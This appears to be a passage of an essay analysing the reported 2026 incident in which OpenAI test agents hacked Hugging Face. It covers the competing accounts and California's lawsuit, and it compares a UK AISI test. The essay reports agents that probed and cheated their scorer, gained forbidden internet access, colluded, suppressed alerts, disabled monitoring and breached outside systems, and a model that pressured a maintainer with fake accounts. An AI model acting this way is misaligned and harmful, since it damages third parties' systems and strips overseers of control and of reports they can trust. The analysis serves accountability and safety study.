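OpenAI published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. It calls the attack a "warning shot" and refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed". It mainly blames misalignment, meaning that a model pursues something its developers did not intend. The agents cheated, persisted with impossible tasks, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. OpenAI's training of the model mainly responsible had reinforced attempts to cheat by probing the systems around the task, and these attempts had become more common during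 training.

The same account contains some of the best evidence against the company:

- OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It ran this software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on this test. OpenAI estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.
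- In a later experiment, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of over 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software.
- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The managers who handled an outage caused by the agents in early July did not understand the significance of this, and testing resumed.

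The misalignment was an unsolved problem, because nobody knows how to train a capable model that never behaves this way. The missing monitor was a known defect, because OpenAI already had the fix. The company's failure to act on the May warning was an institutional problem.

The estimate about the monitor may be too generous. OpenAI has improved its monitoring since July, partly using what it learned from the attack, so the version it had at the time might have done worse. But leaving the monitor off would be hard to defend. A monitor that only reads and raises an alarm would not have affected the models' scores, unlike ordinary safeguards, which would have spoiled the test by making the models refuse to hack.

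OpenAI gave similar explanations for other incidents. In a September statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said it had seen and reported early signs of agents misusing the internet before July, but that the field had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. In June, agents breached a Medicare data portal, and the Australian government didn't hear about it for almost three months (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). OpenAI called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" and admitted it should have notified the government sooner. A week later, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the models had acted "in ways they were not directed to" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026).

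No reporting standard existed, partly because these incidents were new. That is a poor excuse for delay, because a company doesn't need a standard to tell someone that its software has broken into their computer.

### What METR was there to investigate

METR agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and repair plans. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, apart from removals the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

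Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators. This concern influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

Their report is therefore a technical account. It is the best available evidence of why the agents attacked, but it wasn't meant to establish whether OpenAI should have been running the test. METR has since called for broader investigations. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to examine which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs produced the behaviour, and whether the developer's fixes would address the causes.

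### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok". It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety, and so combines a legal framing with an institutional one.

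The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had made only 27 of those incidents public. The total does not show how serious the other incidents were, since opening one forbidden web page might count as much as the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders can't judge their severity because, according to the state, OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

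| | OpenAI, August 2026 | METR | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Misaligned models, along with missing safeguards and missed warnings | Agents trying to understand and fool the scorer, often because their tasks were impossible | A decision to test dangerous models without proper oversight |
| Could OpenAI have expected it? | Some early signs should have led to an earlier response | Outside the investigation's scope | Yes, entirely |
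| Remedy | Better training, isolation and monitoring | Independent investigations | Court orders, penalties and the surrender of profits |
| Main evidence | Its own records | More than 70,000 messages and about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI | OpenAI's statements, its replies to subpoenas, and later incidents |

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri as saying that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for recognising misaligned behaviour. The case is less than three weeks old, and the state still has to prove its allegations.

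### Public nuisance

In California law, a nuisance is something that harms people's health or interferes with their use of property. It is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once, as smoke from a factory might. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, so a court weighs the harm against the usefulness of the conduct. A judge can then order the defendant to "abate" the nuisance, meaning end it or clean it up.

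The state does not have to show that anyone bought a defective product. This matters because product liability law mostly covers things that companies sell, and the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A company can cause harm without selling anything, as when a factory pollutes a river.

California has used nuisance law against large companies before. In 2017 a state appeals court upheld a judgment against three companies over lead paint, because they or their predecessors had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. They later settled for $305 million. Judges elsewhere have been more cautious. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it did not want nuisance law to cover claims that belong under product liability law. That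 objection is weaker here, because California's complaint is about how OpenAI ran its tests, not about a product it sold.

The first of two stronger objections is that the attack hit one company and a handful of its customers' datasets, which is not obviously an injury to the public. The state replies that any computer connected to the internet could be attacked next. Courts can act against a threatened nuisance, but the state would have to show that further attacks are likely.

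OpenAI can also argue that there is nothing left to abate. The attack ended in July, and the company says it has since isolated its tests better and required monitoring for its most capable models. The state answers that the incidents weren't limited to Hugging Face. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

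### Unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. To prove fraud, the state only has to show that the company's statements were likely to deceive the public. It doesn't have to find a customer who relied on them or lost money. As in the eight states' suits over chatbots, the state also doesn't have to prove that a safer design existed.

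The state alleges that OpenAI assured people it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own policies. OpenAI has admitted that its monitors did not run on these tests. But a general promise to be careful does not become a lie because the care failed, so much will depend on exactly what OpenAI said about internal testing and whether it was true at the time. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists a very general promise, that "safety will be prioritized", among the concessions his office obtained when OpenAI restructured. A breach of such a broad promise would be hard to prove.

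The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, so the total depends on what a judge counts as a violation. The maximum would be $400,000 if the judge counted only 80 losses of control, but $5 billion if the judge counted one misleading assurance to each of a million Californians. In an earlier case about pelvic implants, California courts counted misleading communications one by one and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $302 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

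Florida took a broader approach when it sued over ChatGPT in June. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state's complaint has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Because ChatGPT is a product that millions of people use, Florida could add claims that would be hard to apply to an unreleased prototype.

### Is an unsolved problem an excuse?

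OpenAI's answer that every lab faces the same challenge is partly right. Labs can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape from their tests, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), and researchers say that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents. From this one might argue that no one was at fault:

1. The harm happened because the agents were misaligned.
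2. Nobody knows how to prevent misalignment reliably.
3. A company is not at fault for failing to do what nobody can do.
4. Therefore OpenAI was not at fault.

The first three steps may be true, but the fourth doesn't follow. Besides training the models, OpenAI decided to test them without ordinary safeguards, to leave the monitor off, and to carry on after the warning signs in May. The lack of a solution to misalignment doesn't excuse any of these decisions, and it makes the last two harder to defend, because a company that can't trust its agents has more reason to watch them.

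Foreseeability counts against OpenAI too, because if every major lab had identified the problem, OpenAI must have known about it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from reports Anthropic published with its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Most of the 24 probably happened during real use, not in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

"Entirely foreseeable" is still probably too strong. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators who worked with METR wrote that the attack had been a surprise. If it surprised someone who studies these risks for a living, an ordinary engineer could hardly have predicted hundreds of agents working together for days. But OpenAI only needed to foresee the kind of harm, and by July it had already seen agents getting onto the internet without permission.

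If a company's warnings can be used against it, as Google's safety research was in *Garcia*, companies may write less down. Catalogues like METR's depend partly on what companies choose to publish. California's complaint gives them a reason to disclose more, because it treats OpenAI's silence about most of the 80 incidents as part of the offence.

A duty to report would leave companies less choice about whether to disclose incidents. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sent the European Commission a report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over, though the Commission would not say when the report arrived. In the United States, after the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One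 of them, Pat Ryan, says the company refused to answer.

### When is it careless to run the test at all?

Judge Hand's comparison of costs can also apply to the decision to run a test. Suppose a test is worth $50 million to a lab, and an escape would do $1 billion of damage to other people.

| Chance of escape | Expected damage | What a careful lab would do |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, with no monitor | $20 million | Run the test only if no affordable precaution exists |
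| 0.2%, with a monitor that costs $1 million | $2 million | Buy the monitor and run the test |
| 10%, and no monitor works | $100 million | Not run the test |

In the last row, the problem is unsolved and no engineer could have made the test safer. Running it would still be careless, because the expected damage is twice what the test is worth. In practice, nobody knows these probabilities precisely. But a lab that can't say whether the chance of damage is 2% or 10% doesn't know whether it should run the test, and the damage would fall on outsiders who never agreed to the risk.

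OpenAI could have stopped. After the attack it paused some training and put its largest planned training run on hold. A court could therefore examine the earlier decision to resume testing after the July outage. OpenAI might reply that the managers in charge didn't know what another team had seen in May. That defence is weak in American law, which generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work.

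A firm that demolishes a building with explosives is strictly liable if debris hits a neighbour's house, which means it is liable however careful it was. One reason courts give for applying strict liability to some activities is that reasonable care cannot remove the danger. A firm that argues it could not have made such an activity safe therefore strengthens the case for holding it liable. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed applying strict liability to training and deploying advanced AI, with punitive damages for cases that narrowly missed a catastrophe.

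Under Weil's rule, courts would not have to decide whether each safeguard was adequate, and labs would have a reason to look for precautions nobody has thought of. But a careful lab would pay as much in damages as a careless one for the same accident, and courts would have to decide which models are dangerous enough for the rule to apply. California did not include this theory in its suit.

A regulator could also make the decision in advance. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) compares OpenAI with Waymo. California's motor vehicle department ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways in November 2026 after a series of traffic violations. The department didn't have to prove that any particular design was defective, because Waymo needs its permission to operate. OpenAI needs no comparable permit to test an agent, so Attorney General Rob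 Bonta has to persuade a judge.

### The UK test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to tamper with a real software project during a hacking test and used fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. The institute says no harm resulted.

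Both organisations published explanations in October. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, replayed the scenario to see what might have caused the conduct. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful, so a misunderstanding about whether the target was real can't explain much of the behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may not carry over to real use.

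As their titles suggest, both are mainly investigations of the model. "Dishonesty" accurately describes the use of fake accounts, but the model that used them can't be held responsible. Anthropic built the model and the institute ran the test, so each made decisions it could be asked about, which makes this a small case of Nissenbaum's "many hands".

Commercial pressure, California's explanation, may well have made OpenAI careless, but the British incident suggests that such accidents can happen without it. The institute sells nothing and has no growth targets, yet its test also gave a dangerous model internet access with its safeguards off.

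### Could the victims sue?

The private suits against OpenAI described earlier concern people who used ChatGPT. Someone whose computers an agent breaks into has a different problem, because hacking law generally applies only to people who break in knowingly, as the security researcher Marcus Hutchins points out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. The main federal hacking law lets victims sue, but only if the access was intentional. OpenAI meant to run a hacking test, but probably not to hack Hugging Face.

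A negligence claim doesn't require intent, but it often fails if the victim lost only money. In 2019 California's supreme court refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak recover lost income through negligence, because the leak hadn't damaged their property. A company that spends millions investigating a break-in might face the same objection. Private claimants also need a special injury to sue over a public nuisance, and they can't get damages under the Unfair Competition Law. The state avoids most of these obstacles, but its suit isn't designed to compensate victims for everything they spent.

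Some victims may not want to sue. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI for its help with the investigation. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face special access to its models for security work. This help may be better for Hugging Face than years in court, but it doesn't establish who was at fault.

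### Proposals in the Senate and inquiries in Europe

The Durbin–Hawley bill would treat an agent's unexpected behaviour as part of its design, but it is less clear how a bill about products would apply to a prototype the company never sold.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June 2025, would give developers a safe harbour from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems. To qualify, developers would have to publish documents about how the systems work and where they fail. The professional would remain responsible for checking the result. That arrangement makes some sense for a doctor reading a scan, but when an agent attacks a stranger's computers, there is no professional to check what it does.

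Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could question a company about the model it sells but not about a more capable one it is still testing.

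### Is "rogue AI" a distraction?

Some critics think talk of runaway AI benefits AI companies. Hutchins called OpenAI's July announcement publicity first and an admission second, and said that if he had committed computer crimes, lawyers would have written his press release. The announcement explained what OpenAI's models had done and, a few paragraphs later, did invite security teams to apply for access to them.

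Critics made this charge before the attack. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and two co-authors responded to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They argued that warnings about powerful future minds drew attention away from what companies were already doing, and that those who build AI systems should be accountable for them.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that too few people were ready to acknowledge what the Hugging Face attack implied. The column, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, describes the incident as the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system planning and carrying out such an attack. People who dismiss it as a publicity stunt may miss a real change in what these systems can do.

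In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against the claim that people can worry about only one kind of risk at a time. The experiments didn't test whether calling an agent "rogue" makes people blame the company less, which is closer to what Bonta objects to.

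California's complaint relies on both kinds of concern. It rejects the story of rogue machines but quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The state's case depends on that danger being real, because if the agents were harmless, a judge would have no nuisance to end.
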